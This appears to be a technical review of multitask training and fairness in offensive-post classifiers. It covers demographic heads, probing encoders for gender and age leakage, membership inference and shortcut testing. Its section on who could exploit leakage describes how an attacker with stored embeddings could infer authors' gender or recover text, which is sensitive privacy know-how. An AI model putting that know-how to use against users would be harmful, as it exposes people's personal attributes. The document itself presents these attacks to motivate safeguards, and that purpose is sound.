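The content questions helped more than dialect because they come with human labels and describe in more detail what makes a post offensive. Models trained separately on whether a post is offensive and whether it is intentionally offensive contradicted each other 59 times by labeling a post intentionally offensive but not offensive. The models that learned all five questions never did. More detail about the content probably makes the encoder depend less on individual words, which mislead classifiers about AAE. This is a reason for a company with money for one more round of labeling to ask moderators why a post is offensive before asking who wrote it.

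It's also unclear how much of this carries over to gender and age. Dialect features appear in the text itself, and the words that a classifier misreads in AAE are often the same words that identify the dialect. A writer's gender shows only weakly in a single post, so the encoder learns less about the meaning of words from a gender head, and some of what it does learn will be about topics that men and women tend to write about. Age may be closer to dialect where generations use different slang, but none of these experiments tested that.

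### Predicting the identities that a comment mentions

Heads that predict which groups a comment mentions have worked better. Vaidya and colleagues summarised performance on nine identities in one score, a kind of average AUC that gives most weight to the identities where the model does worst. Their best model without a second task scored 0.9325, and their model with identity heads scored 0.9407. For gay, Black, Muslim and Jewish people, they also measured how often the model ranks a toxic comment that doesn't mention the group as more toxic than a harmless comment that does. This improved by 5% to 7% on average, so the model was less likely to treat the mention itself as toxic.

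Unlike most work in this area, the study also tested a model whose extra heads predicted five kinds of toxicity, such as threats and insults. It scored 0.9317, no better than the models without a second task. Identity labels helped here and additional content labels didn't, the reverse of Spliethöver's result. The two results would both make sense if an extra task helps when it teaches the model to distinguish things the classifier confuses. Classifiers mistake the word "gay" for an insult, and training a head to recognise mentions of gay people encourages the encoder to represent the two separately.

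Vaidya and colleagues didn't test their identity heads without the triple weight on harmless comments that mention an identity, and they credit the weighting for part of the improvement. Only 405,130 of their 1.8 million comments had human identity labels, and a model labeled the rest. They base their estimate of the practical benefit on 27,677 harmless comments that mention an identity, but in their table 27,677 is the number of toxic comments that do, and about 164,000 are harmless.

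Faal, Yu and Schmitt (2021), in *Domain Adaptation Multi-task Deep Neural Network for Mitigating Unintended Bias*, got a similar result on the same comments without extra weights. They continued BERT's pretraining on the comments, then trained five heads to predict mentions of gender, religion, race, sexual orientation and disability. After two rounds of this, they added the toxicity head and trained everything together. Their combined identity score rose from 0.9499 to 0.9508 with the extra pretraining and to 0.9567 with the heads. The gains were largest for harmless comments about sexual orientation.

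Some of Faal and colleagues' figures are hard to explain. When they added the heads, the share of toxic comments the model caught rose from 76% to 90%, and the share of its flags that were correct also rose slightly. That would be a huge improvement, and it fits poorly with a change of 0.006 in the identity score. They also compared their results for each identity group only with the BERT model that had no extra pretraining, and they had no control with unrelated extra heads.

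Together, the two studies are reasonable evidence that identity heads reduce wrong flags on comments about particular groups. But the company's problem is wrong flags on comments by women, who may not mention their gender. When they don't, the encoder has no identity word to separate from the insult, so these results are a weak reason to add a head that predicts the author's gender.

### A second task without demographic labels

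A second task can help the worst-served group even when it uses no demographic labels. In *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes*, Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues (2023) trained BERT to detect toxic comments and to fill in hidden words in the same comments. They also penalised large values in the shared representation, which limits how much information it can carry.

Their argument starts from a model with two features. The core feature depends on the true label, and the spurious feature depends on the demographic attribute, which happens to match the label in 90% of the training data. The core feature is noisier (variance 0.6 against 0.1), so a classifier tends to rely on the spurious one, and it fails on the people for whom the match doesn't hold. Now suppose the network must also reconstruct both features after someone has added random noise with variance 1. The best weight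 for reconstructing a feature with variance σ² and a mean of +1 or −1 is

w = (σ² + 1) / (σ² + 1 + 1)

This gives 1.6 / 2.6 = 0.62 for the core feature and 1.1 / 2.1 = 0.52 for the spurious one, so the reconstruction task favours the core feature. If the shared layer has little capacity, it represents the core feature at the expense of the spurious one. In a simulation by Kulkarni and colleagues, adding the reconstruction task under this condition raised accuracy for the worst-off group from 64% to 94%. When the shared layer had plenty of capacity, adding the same task lowered that group's accuracy from 48% to zero.

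A demographic head would do the opposite in this model. The spurious feature reveals the attribute that the head has to predict, so the head would strengthen the feature that misleads the classifier. The model leaves out the main argument for a demographic head, which is that words can mean different things in different groups.

On real comments the benefit was smaller. Kulkarni and colleagues divided the comments into 16 overlapping groups by whether they were toxic and which of eight identities they mentioned, and measured accuracy in the worst group. In the group of harmless comments that mention Black people, for instance, accuracy is 100% minus the false positive rate. Worst-group accuracy was 61.3% with ordinary training and 68.2% with their method. A method that uses group labels throughout training to reduce the worst group's loss reached 69.9%, so their method achieved most of that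 gain without using the labels throughout training.

Using a 5% sample of the data, they also compared two ways of choosing the final model. The first picked the model with the highest average accuracy on the validation data, which requires no group labels. The second picked the model with the highest accuracy on its worst-performing group, which requires group labels only for the validation data.

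| Training | Worst-group accuracy, chosen by average | Worst-group accuracy, chosen by worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity only | 51.6% | 67.4% |
| Plus hidden words | 58.3% | 68.5% |
| Plus hidden words and penalty | 53.7% | 69.4% |

The second task added at most 7 points, about as much as the results varied between seeds. Choosing the model by its performance on its worst group added between 10 and 16 points, but with ordinary training it lowered average accuracy from 83.9% to 81.4%. The validation data had only 2,039 comments. Amir and colleagues had little success choosing random seeds this way, but Kulkarni and colleagues also varied settings such as the learning rate, which probably made their models differ more. Their groups depend on who a comment mentions, so the company would have to check whether the same approach works when groups depend on the author. It could do that with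 a few thousand gender labels and no gender head.

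## Checking whether the representation reveals gender and age

A positive demographic weight is meant to increase leakage. When the gender head can only guess, its average loss is ln 2, or 0.69. The loss can fall below that only if the encoder's 768 numbers contain information about gender, so training rewards the encoder for including it. Since the head is usually a single linear layer, other simple classifiers can use the information too. But the demographic heads that Hung and colleagues used in pretraining made neither gender nor age easier to predict.

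A model trained with λ = 0, which removes the head's influence on the representation, also leaks information about gender and age. A pretrained encoder has already learned a lot about how different people write, and the main task strengthens some features that happen to correlate with gender. To measure how much leakage the head adds, the company has to probe two models, one trained with that influence and one without.

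### How to probe an encoder

Engineers first have to decide which vector to probe, because a model produces several. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to summarise hospital notes and probed two vectors that such a system might store. A linear probe recovered the patient's recorded gender with 76.9% accuracy from the vector at the end of the prompt and 99.7% from the average of the vectors for the whole prompt. Chance was 50%, and the second figure is probably so high because hospital notes usually call the patient "he" or "she". A company that probed the first vector but stored the second would badly underestimate how accurately gender could be recovered from its stored data.

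The engineers then freeze the encoder and run it on posts by people whose writing it has never seen. They put all of each person's posts in either the probes' training set or their test set. Otherwise, a probe could learn to recognise a person's writing habits and remember the gender that goes with them. Each set has equal numbers of posts by men and women, so chance accuracy for gender is 50%.

They should train both a linear probe and a small neural network with a hidden layer, because linear probes can miss a lot of demographic information. In *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) used a mathematical procedure to erase from chest X-ray representations what a linear classifier could read about patients' sex, race and age. In one encoder, linear and nonlinear probes for sex both had an AUC of 0.998 before the erasure. Afterward, the linear probe's AUC was 0.683,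 where 0.5 is chance, and the nonlinear probe's was 0.994. Parikh and colleagues also found, on chest X-rays, that nonlinear probes recovered demographic information that linear probes missed.

A probe's accuracy needs a lower and an upper bound to mean much. The usual lower bound is chance, and the upper bound is the accuracy of a model trained only to predict gender from the same posts. The share of the available information that the probe recovers is roughly

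(probe − lower bound) / (upper bound − lower bound)

If chance is 50%, the dedicated model reaches 70% and the probe reaches 60%, the share is one half.

Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* for a stricter lower bound, the accuracy of a classifier that only counts words and letter sequences. Chance is the right bound for measuring what someone could learn from the vectors without seeing the posts. Engineers need the stricter bound to test whether the encoder has inferred anything that isn't obvious from the wording.

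### Leakage without a demographic target

The best-known probing experiment on this question is in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018). Elazar and Goldberg trained small recurrent networks on tweets and chose main tasks with no inherent connection to demographics. They removed emojis and mentions of other users from the tweets, then trained the networks on two tasks: predicting whether the emojis had been positive or negative, and predicting whether the tweet had mentioned another user. They balanced the data so that knowing an author's group did not help with the main task.

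Elazar and Goldberg's gender and age labels covered 436 Twitter users, whom annotators had looked up on LinkedIn, with up to 1,000 tweets each. They split age into 18 to 34 and 35 or over. The race labels, which came from a larger collection of tweets, are weaker. They were based partly on the words in the tweets, so they track African American English at least as much as race. Elazar and Goldberg call this an extreme case, in which the language is very predictive of the attribute.

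After training each network on its main task, they froze it and trained a new network to predict the attribute from its representation. They then repeated the experiment with gradient reversal. The table gives accuracies in percent, and chance is 50% throughout.

| Main task | Attribute | Model trained only on the attribute | Probe, no demographic target | Probe, after gradient reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
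| Emoji sentiment | Race | 83.9 | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mentions | Race | 83.9 | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mentions | Gender | 67.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mentions | Age | 64.8 | 59.4 | 57.3 |

Without any demographic target, the probes recovered between 43% and 64% of what a dedicated model could. While learning to detect mentions, the networks had also learned a good part of the available information about gender and age.

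Real data are rarely balanced, and imbalance can make leakage worse. Elazar and Goldberg built versions of the data in which, for example, men wrote 80% of the tweets in one class and 20% in the other. They trained and tested the probes on balanced data, so a probe couldn't score well by guessing gender, race or age from the main label. Gender leakage rose from 60.1% to 64.0% and race leakage on the sentiment task from 64.5% to 73.5%, though age leakage hardly changed. The company's data are unbalanced in the same way, since men wrote 300 of the 400 offensive posts in its test.

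They also probed DeepMoji, a public encoder trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis. The probes reached 84.7% for race, 67.2% for gender and 67.1% for age, about as good as models trained only to predict those attributes. Adding a gender head to an encoder like that would add almost nothing to the leakage, which is one reason to measure leakage in the λ = 0 model first.

### A head at chance does not mean the attribute is gone

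The study's main warning is that a new probe can still predict the attribute after gradient reversal, even when the head trained to guess it has fallen to about 50% accuracy and stayed there. In the experiment on sentiment and race, the head's accuracy was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then trained a new probe with the same architecture, which reached 56.0% when trained and tested on the same tweets. It reached 59.7% on 166,000 tweets that had played no part in training.

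During training, the encoder probably only has to hide the attribute from the current version of the head, which keeps adjusting as the encoder changes, whereas a new probe can be trained at length on a frozen encoder. Elazar and Goldberg found that the encoder had not merely memorised how to hide the attributes in its training tweets, since new probes still recovered them from those tweets with 58% to 64% accuracy. Larger heads, stronger gradient reversal and several heads at once all helped in some settings, but none reduced the probes' accuracy to 50%.

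With a positive λ, the accuracy of the company's own gender head is also only a minimum estimate of the leakage, since a stronger probe may predict gender more accurately. With gradient reversal, the head's accuracy is a very poor measure of leakage, so the engineers need a new probe.

### Probes that fail on new samples

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), which Elazar co-wrote, repeats the earlier study's gender and age experiments and adds test sets from other sources. The probes predict gender and age from the representation of a network trained to detect mentions without gradient reversal. Chance accuracy is again 50%.

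| Test data | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Same collection, different authors | 56.8 | 67.9 |
| New tweets by 100 other authors | 50.9 | not tested |
| Another Twitter dataset | 51.6 | not tested |
| Blogs | 50.9 | 50.6 |
| Hotel reviews | 50.4 | 51.0 |
| Other social media | 50.3 | 50.3 |

The probes worked on unseen authors from the same collection but failed on almost all other data. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned patterns specific to one sample. When 28 volunteers rated tweets whose author's gender the probes had predicted confidently, their ratings for men and women did not differ significantly.

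This weakens the original finding for gender and age, though not for race, which the follow-up left out. An attacker who has the company's vectors and can find out the gender of a few thousand of its users can still train a probe on that collection, and doesn't need it to work anywhere else. But a company that wants to know whether its encoder recognises gender in general should both split the data by author and test the probe on posts from a different month or part of the site, because these results suggest that splitting by author is not enough.

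### Probes of large language models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly probe the internal states of large language models, which a company might use in place of BERT. The probes' scores range from near chance to near perfect, and they depend heavily on how explicitly the text reveals gender or age.

Garg re-examined probes that Chen and colleagues published in 2024, which read users' attributes from the internal states of Llama-2-Chat with 98% accuracy for age and 94% for gender. A classifier that saw only the wording of the conversations reached 98% for age and 92% for gender. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat had written the conversations while playing users of a given age or gender, so the text contained cues to these attributes by design. When Garg trained the wording classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, its accuracy on gender fell to 76%, so it had partly learned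 the writing style of the model that played the users. Garg concludes that we can't tell from the published scores whether Llama-2-Chat represents its users' attributes.

Probes score much lower on real conversations. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used two datasets in which about 2,700 people had talked to language models and reported their own age, gender and other details. They trained linear probes on Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, with no participant's conversations in both the training and test data. In the later layers, the probes generally beat both baselines, random guessing and always choosing the largest group, but for Gemma on the larger dataset the F1 scores were mostly below 0.3. They also asked Kimi K2.6, a stronger model, to guess. It beat the largest-group baseline on gender (58.6 against 49.8) but not on age (50.5 against 52.8).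 Probe accuracy can be modest even when the cue is explicit. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), a probe on Llama-3.2-3B identified whether the user had signed off with a man's or a woman's name with at most 72% accuracy.

A probe can also pick up stereotypes instead of the user's real gender. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) trained probes on introductions in which simulated users stated their age, gender, race or socio-economic status, or stated nothing. The probes reached 100% accuracy on these introductions. The users then talked about hobbies, food and drinks stereotypically associated with a different group. For Llama, the probe predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of such conversations, even though the users had stated their gender at the start. If the company's encoder behaves like this, leakage can harm people through false conclusions about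 them as well as true ones.

### Who could exploit the leakage

The risk of leakage is greatest when a team or supplier receives the vectors but not the posts. Companies pass embeddings to search, recommendation and analytics systems, often under looser access rules than they apply to the text. Liu and colleagues give the example of an analyst or service provider who is allowed to read stored vectors but not the documents. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) tests such an attacker, who sees only numbers from inside a language model. Across 300 synthetic authors, the attacker's age estimates were off by 6.6 years on average, compared with 11.3 for guessing the median age every time.

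Text can also be recovered from some embeddings. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained a model to reconstruct short texts of 60 to 80 characters from their embeddings. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions exactly, ignoring capitalization and spacing. They did not measure whether this revealed attributes such as gender, but anyone who recovers the text can run any classifier on it.

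A vendor who reuses the encoder can do more, because its weights let the vendor turn any text into vectors, including text by people who never used the company's site. If the company trained the encoder with a gender head, the encoder is already tuned to tell men's writing from women's, and the vendor needs only a small labeled sample to use it for that, for example to target advertising.

An insider who keeps the demographic head doesn't need the sample. The head has about 1,500 weights, which fit in a file of about 6 kilobytes.

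Attackers can also combine posts by the same author. If a probe were right about the author's gender for 60% of posts and its mistakes were independent, a majority vote over 25 posts would be right 85% of the time. The true figure is lower because people who write unusually do so in most of their posts, so the probe's mistakes aren't independent. Still, the company should also test a probe on each user's average vector, not just on single posts.

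The encoder is responsible for less of this harm if the attacker could have used the text instead. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) reports that a language model inferred gender from users' chat histories with an F1 score of 0.76, after everything the users had said about themselves had been removed. Always choosing the larger group scored 0.52. For age, the scores were 0.51 and 0.23. For half of the users, the model needed only the first 5% of the history to infer gender, but 70% to infer age. An attacker who can read the chat histories therefore gains little from the company's vectors. A positive λ does the most additional damage when others can get the vectors but not the text.

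### Safeguards

The company should delete the demographic head when training ends, including copies in saved checkpoints and backups. This stops an insider from using the head to infer users' demographics, but anyone with the vectors and some labels can train a replacement. Similarly, if the company used a dialect head under the EU's Article 4a and then deleted the dialect labels, as that article requires, the encoder would probably still reveal dialect.

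Restricting access to the vectors is more effective. The moderation system can return a decision without exposing the representation, and the company can give other teams that need embeddings a λ = 0 encoder instead. Stored vectors need the same permissions and deletion dates as the posts, and Elaasar and Lopes also recommend access controls on them. A contract can forbid a vendor from inferring users' attributes, but the company would have trouble detecting a breach.

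If the company does export a vector, it should probe that exact vector. Liu and colleagues used gradient reversal on the vector at the end of the prompt to hide the patient's recorded race. With five equally common groups, their probes fell to about 20% accuracy, which is chance. On the average over the whole prompt, which they had not targeted, the linear probe still reached 32%. The protection weakened with more training. A nonlinear probe on the targeted vector was 20.6% accurate after 1,200 steps and 22.8% accurate after 2,000, so the engineers need to probe again each time they retrain.

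The classifier's decisions reveal a little about gender whatever the company does with its vectors. In the company's test, the classifier flagged 275 of 1,000 posts by men and 170 of 1,000 by women. Someone who saw only the flags and guessed "man" for flagged posts and "woman" for the rest would be right for 1,105 of the 2,000 posts, or 55%. A useless model can also have low leakage. Parikh and colleagues included a model that gave every patient the same output, which revealed nothing about demographics and was useless for diagnosis.

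### Revealing who was in the training data

Attribute leakage lets someone infer that the author of a post is probably a woman. Membership inference is a different attack, which reveals that a particular person's data helped to train the model. That is sensitive if, say, all the training data came from psychiatric patients. The attack works because models tend to do better on examples they trained on. Askari and Golnari found almost no connection between how much a model encodes about a person and how exposed that person is to membership inference, but they tested this on chest X-rays, not text.

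They took 15,000 patients from each of two public X-ray collections and used image encoders without retraining them. On each encoder they trained 200 small classifiers to recognise diseases, each on a random half of the patients set aside for the audit, so that each of these patients was in the training data of exactly 100 classifiers. They gave each patient an exposure score for how well they could separate the scores of the 100 classifiers trained on that patient from the scores of the other 100, where 0.5 means no exposure and 1 means complete exposure. They also used a linear probe to measure how clearly each patient's sex, age group and, in one collection, race showed in the encoder's representation.

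In the collection with race labels, Askari and Golnari ran 72 comparisons between these two measures. The strongest correlation was 0.035, and even at the upper end of the margin of error, demographic encoding explained less than 0.2% of the variation in exposure. Because a non-significant result can mean too little data, they required the whole confidence interval for each correlation to lie between −0.1 and 0.1. All 72 comparisons met this requirement, as did 22 of 28 in the second collection. The six exceptions were all for age in the more complex classifiers, where patients whose age showed more clearly were slightly less exposed.

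The classifier's size and training time mattered far more. With the encoder that specialised in radiology, the attack's overall AUC was 0.694 against a linear classifier and 0.907 against a neural network trained for 30 passes through the data, although the two classifiers were about equally good at diagnosis. Cutting the network's training to 5 passes lowered the attack's AUC to 0.694. Patients with many findings or unusual images were also more exposed to the attack.

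Askari and Golnari then applied the linear erasure procedure and repeated the measurements. The attack worked about as well as before, with its AUC going from 0.698 to 0.700 for one encoder and from 0.907 to 0.913 for the other. But erasure did change the gaps between age groups in underdiagnosis, the rate at which the classifier calls ill patients healthy. With the first encoder, this rate was 16.7 percentage points higher for patients under 40 than for the largest age group, and erasure reduced the gap to 5.4 points. With the radiology encoder, the gap fell only from 13.6 to 10.1 points. For patients aged 80 or over, the rate with the first encoder went from 2.7 points below that of the largest group to 3.5 points above it. Diagnostic AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.02.

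These fairness results come from three random seeds, and nonlinear probes could still recover much of the demographic information, so the classifiers may have kept access to some of it. The results still count somewhat against a positive λ for age, because the gaps mostly narrowed when the encoder revealed less. A separate test is needed to determine whether a classifier uses the information its encoder reveals.

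None of the encoders had a demographic target, so the study doesn't show whether adding one would change exposure to membership inference. Its results suggest that a company worried about these attacks should first look at how large its classifier is and how long it trains. But if the company adds two million gender-labeled posts to train a gender head, someone could try to detect whether the people who wrote those posts are in the training data.

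## Testing whether the model uses the attribute it encodes

Even if a probe recovers authors' gender from the company's encoder with 65% accuracy, the engineers don't know whether gender affects which posts the classifier flags. Making the encoder less sensitive to gender should narrow the gap between men and women if the classifier's use of gender causes it, but may do nothing if the cause is biased labels.

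### Why a successful probe is not enough

The offensiveness head computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, and it can give any of them a weight of zero. Take a representation with two numbers. One measures hostility and is 2 for a certain post. The other measures style and is +1 if the post reads like a woman's and −1 if it reads like a man's. Here are two possible heads:

| Head's score | Probability of "offensive", woman's style | Probability of "offensive", man's style |
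|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × hostility − 2 | 60% | 60% |
| 1.2 × hostility − 0.5 × style − 2 | 48% | 71% |

At a threshold of 50%, the second head removes the post only if it reads like a man's. A probe gets the same accuracy in both cases because the representation is the same.

Leakage limits how differently a classifier can treat two groups. As in the company's test, a gap of about 10 points in flag rates is enough to guess gender with 55% accuracy. So if the best possible probe reached only 55%, the flag rates could differ by at most 10 points, and if it did no better than chance, they would have to be equal. Elazar and Goldberg show that flag rates must be equal when there is no leakage, and add that error rates must be equal too on balanced data like theirs. The second claim needs a further assumption, because on balanced data a classifier that judged every man's post correctly and every woman's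 post wrongly would flag both groups equally often. Leakage sets only the maximum gap, so with 65% accuracy the flag rates could differ by anywhere from 0 to 30 points.

Encoders also keep information that their task doesn't need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe for tense was still 82.8% accurate, where chance was 50%, and it was 82.9% accurate on a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When a network started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. The company's encoder was also pretrained, so a gender probe may mostly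 pick up what BERT had learned before it was trained on moderated posts.

An encoder may contain only features that matter for the task and still reveal a user's group, because those features can differ between groups. Parikh and colleagues point out that this can happen, for instance, when a disease has different symptoms in men and women. If men's posts contain more threats, an encoder that registered only threats would leak gender, and removing the leak would remove the evidence of threats.

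Researchers who probe medical imaging models now often caution that a model may encode an attribute without using it. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) reports that classifiers could recover patients' sex, age and race from image embeddings, but that this does not prove that a model uses them as shortcuts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites work on synthetic brain scans in which the network encoded signals that it did not use for the main task.

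### Erasing the attribute from a finished model

One way to test whether a model uses an attribute is to remove it from the representation and see whether the predictions change. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT and grammatical properties. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, removed the direction the classifier relied on, and repeated this until no linear classifier beat always guessing the most common answer by more than one percentage point. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered representations.

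They needed two controls. Deleting any directions from a vector may damage it, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. The deleted directions may also have carried information besides the property, so they gave the model the property's true value and retrained its last layer. If performance recovered, losing the property was enough to explain the drop.

A probe could predict whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for the commonest answer. Yet after Elazar and colleagues had erased this information, BERT's accuracy at predicting words went from 94.0% to 94.2%. When they erased whether a word belonged to a name, accuracy fell to 83.1%, compared with 92.6% after random deletions. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure (0.085). Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship,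 but the phrase example alone shows that a model can encode something it doesn't use at that layer. (BERT may have used it in an earlier one.)

The company could test in an afternoon whether its existing classifier uses gender. Its engineers would erase gender from the stored vectors, apply the same offensiveness head, and compare the false positive rates for men and women before and after. Askari and Golnari ran a similar test on chest X-rays, and most of the age gaps narrowed after erasure. But erasure also removes information about topics and phrases that correlate with gender, and it can't show what would happen if the company trained a new encoder with a gender head.

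### How shortcut testing works

Shortcut testing covers that case because it varies how much the encoder learns about the attribute during training. Brown and colleagues developed it for medical images in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They chose age as their main example because it is a hard case, since older people get some diseases more often and using age can therefore be justified. The user of the test decides how large a gain in performance is needed for the use of age not to count as a shortcut.

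Their main experiment used a public collection of chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. The task was to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The procedure was:

1. Train a network to detect effusion, freeze it, and train a linear layer to predict the patient's age from its last internal layer. The average error in years measures encoding, and a larger error means that the network encodes less about age.
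2. Add an age head and train the network on both tasks, with λ scaling the signal from the age head to the shared encoder. Brown and colleagues used 25 values of λ, from strongly positive to strongly negative, and trained five networks with different random seeds for each, 125 in all.
3. Freeze each network and measure its age encoding with a new linear layer, as in step 1.
4. Measure each network's performance and unfairness on the same test images.
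5. Discard the networks that perform badly. Brown and colleagues set the limit at an AUC of 0.8, which they call arbitrary.
6. Compute the rank correlation between age error and unfairness over the remaining networks.

The rank correlation is 1 if both measures put the networks in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Since a larger age error means less encoding, a negative correlation means networks that encode more about age are less fair, which is the sign of a shortcut.

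To calculate the unfairness score without dividing patients into age groups, Brown and colleagues fitted one logistic curve to the true positive rate as a function of age and another to the false positive rate, then averaged the absolute values of the two slopes. A score of zero means neither rate rises or falls steadily with age. A score of 0.01 means the odds of a positive prediction change by about 10.5% for every ten years of age. The score would not detect unfairness in a classifier that made errors equally often for the youngest and oldest patients but fewer for those in between.

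Without an age head, the effusion networks had an average age error of 11.9 years, compared with 6.4 years for a network trained only to predict age and 13.6 years for always guessing the average age. So the effusion networks had picked up roughly a quarter of the available age information. Networks trained to detect effusion and two other findings had unfairness scores between 0.01 and 0.02.

### Results on X-rays and skin photographs

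To check that the test could tell whether a shortcut was present, Brown and colleagues made two more versions of the training data by dropping some of the images. In one, patients with effusion were on average 11.2 years older than patients without it. In the other, the two groups were about the same age.

| Training data | Age difference between patients with and without effusion | Rank correlation of age error and unfairness | p-value |
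|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Age linked to effusion | 11.2 years | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Balanced | about zero | 0.116 | 0.22 |

The test worked as it should. The correlation was strong where Brown and colleagues had added a shortcut, absent where they had removed it, and weak in the original data. They got similar results for the other two findings.

The experiment also shows that probing a network for age is, by itself, a poor way to judge its fairness. Brown and colleagues compared networks that encoded age about equally well, with errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years. The 24 networks trained on balanced data had an average unfairness score of 0.0016, while the 43 trained on the linked data averaged 0.0384, and the two ranges did not overlap. If a score of 0.0384 applied to the true positive rate, a network that caught 80% of cases at age 50 would catch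 about 85% at age 60, or 73% if the trend ran the other way. With a score of 0.0016, the rate would change by less than half a percentage point.

A positive λ, which the company is considering, did very little on the original data. Networks that encoded age more strongly than the ordinary ones performed about as well and overlapped with them on the plot of fairness against performance. Networks that encoded age less strongly were slightly fairer but performed worse. The weak correlation in the original data therefore probably comes mostly from the negative values of λ. On the linked data, gradient reversal cut unfairness by about half and reduced performance only slightly.

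On another public collection, Brown and colleagues tested whether a network that detects an enlarged heart used the patient's race, which the records gave as Black or White. They measured how strongly a network encoded race by how accurately a classifier could recognise it. The rank correlation between this accuracy and the gap in error rates was 0.469, so networks that encoded race more strongly tended to have larger gaps. Some of the networks were fairer than the ordinary one and performed just as well.

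The last case was a network that identifies skin conditions from photographs. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, a much bigger difference than for effusion. The network had picked up about 60% of the available age information and was far less likely to recognise acne in older patients, with unfairness scores of 0.058 to 0.076. These results suggested a shortcut, but the rank correlation was only −0.177 (p = 0.075). Brown and colleagues conclude that age encoding is not the main source of the unfairness. They suggest other causes, such as acne that looks different or is harder to recognise in some patients, too few examples, or worse labels.

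That conclusion seems right, but the difference between "no shortcut" for acne and "a shortcut" for effusion in the original data is slight. A correlation over about 100 networks has a margin of error of roughly 0.2, so −0.177 and −0.224 are practically the same result, even though they fall on opposite sides of a significance threshold. Both suggest that encoding has a small effect at most.

### Evidence from text

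All of these results come from images. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) studied text in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* They compared eight ways of training a classifier and measured the leakage and group gap of each. One task was to predict whether a tweet was happy or sad, with dialect as the protected attribute. The other was to predict people's occupations from biographies collected by De-Arteaga and colleagues, with gender as the protected attribute. Some methods were designed to hide the attribute, and others only to equalise error rates. The table shows five of the eight methods, with the gap in true positive rate in percentage points.

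| Method | Tweets: leakage | Tweets: gap | Biographies: leakage | Biographies: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.9% | 38.8 | 98.0% | 14.9 |
| Adversarial heads that the encoder learns to defeat | 78.8% | 9.6 | 88.6% | 9.4 |
| Resampling to equalise error rates | 88.4% | 9.4 | 98.0% | 10.5 |
| Attribute as an input, with balanced training | 100% | 9.9 | 100% | 9.6 |
| Contrastive loss that mixes the groups | 54.2% | 11.9 | 76.3% | 15.7 |

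Resampling did not change leakage, but it cut the gap on tweets by three quarters. The model that received the attribute as an input leaked it completely and was among the fairest. The contrastive loss hid gender and dialect best, but its gap on biographies was as large as with ordinary training. Shen and colleagues found that the correlation between low leakage and small gaps was 0.072 on tweets and −0.222 on biographies, so on biographies less leakage went with slightly larger gaps.

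These correlations are rough because Shen and colleagues computed them from 20,000 simulated points for each of five groups of methods, so they rest on only a handful of methods. They also kept the text encoder frozen and trained only the layers above it, and none of the eight methods added a head to strengthen the model's encoding of the attribute. But the individual comparisons in the table still show that a developer can't infer fairness from a leakage score. In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) similarly distinguish fairness in a model's performance from the associations it has learned between protected attributes and loaded words, such as slurs or prestigious job titles.

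Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) studied the same biographies in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, and their results suggest the opposite. They trained one type of network on four versions of its input. The first used ordinary word vectors. The second used a well-known debiasing method, which finds the direction in the vectors that separates words like "he" and "she" and removes it from neutral words but not from gendered ones. The third deleted the gendered words from the text, and the fourth removed the gender direction from every word. After training, they probed each network for the gender of the person described.

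| Input | Occupation accuracy | Average gap in true positive rate | Accuracy of gender probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vectors | 81.8% | 9.1 points | 86% |
| Gender removed from neutral words | 80.7% | 11.9 points | 88% |
| Gendered words deleted | 80.4% | 7.0 points | 68% |
| Gender removed from all words | 81.7% | 6.9 points | 66% |

The standard debiasing method made the gap bigger. To explain this, Prost and colleagues measured how far each word points in the male or female direction and averaged the results over each biography. With ordinary vectors, the averages for men and women overlapped heavily, because about 95% of the words in a biography are neutral and their small, irregular gender components obscure those of the gendered words. The gendered words alone separated men from women clearly. Removing the neutral words' gender components therefore left a clear signal, from which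 the network could learn a direct link between gender and occupation.

This is the best reason in the text literature to worry about a positive λ, which also gives the main head a cleaner signal of gender. The comparison isn't exact, because debiasing changed the input vectors, whereas a gender head changes the encoder and may teach it other things. Prost and colleagues also report a single figure for each network, with no margin of error, so it's unclear how much of the rise from 9.1 to 11.9 points would remain if the networks were retrained.

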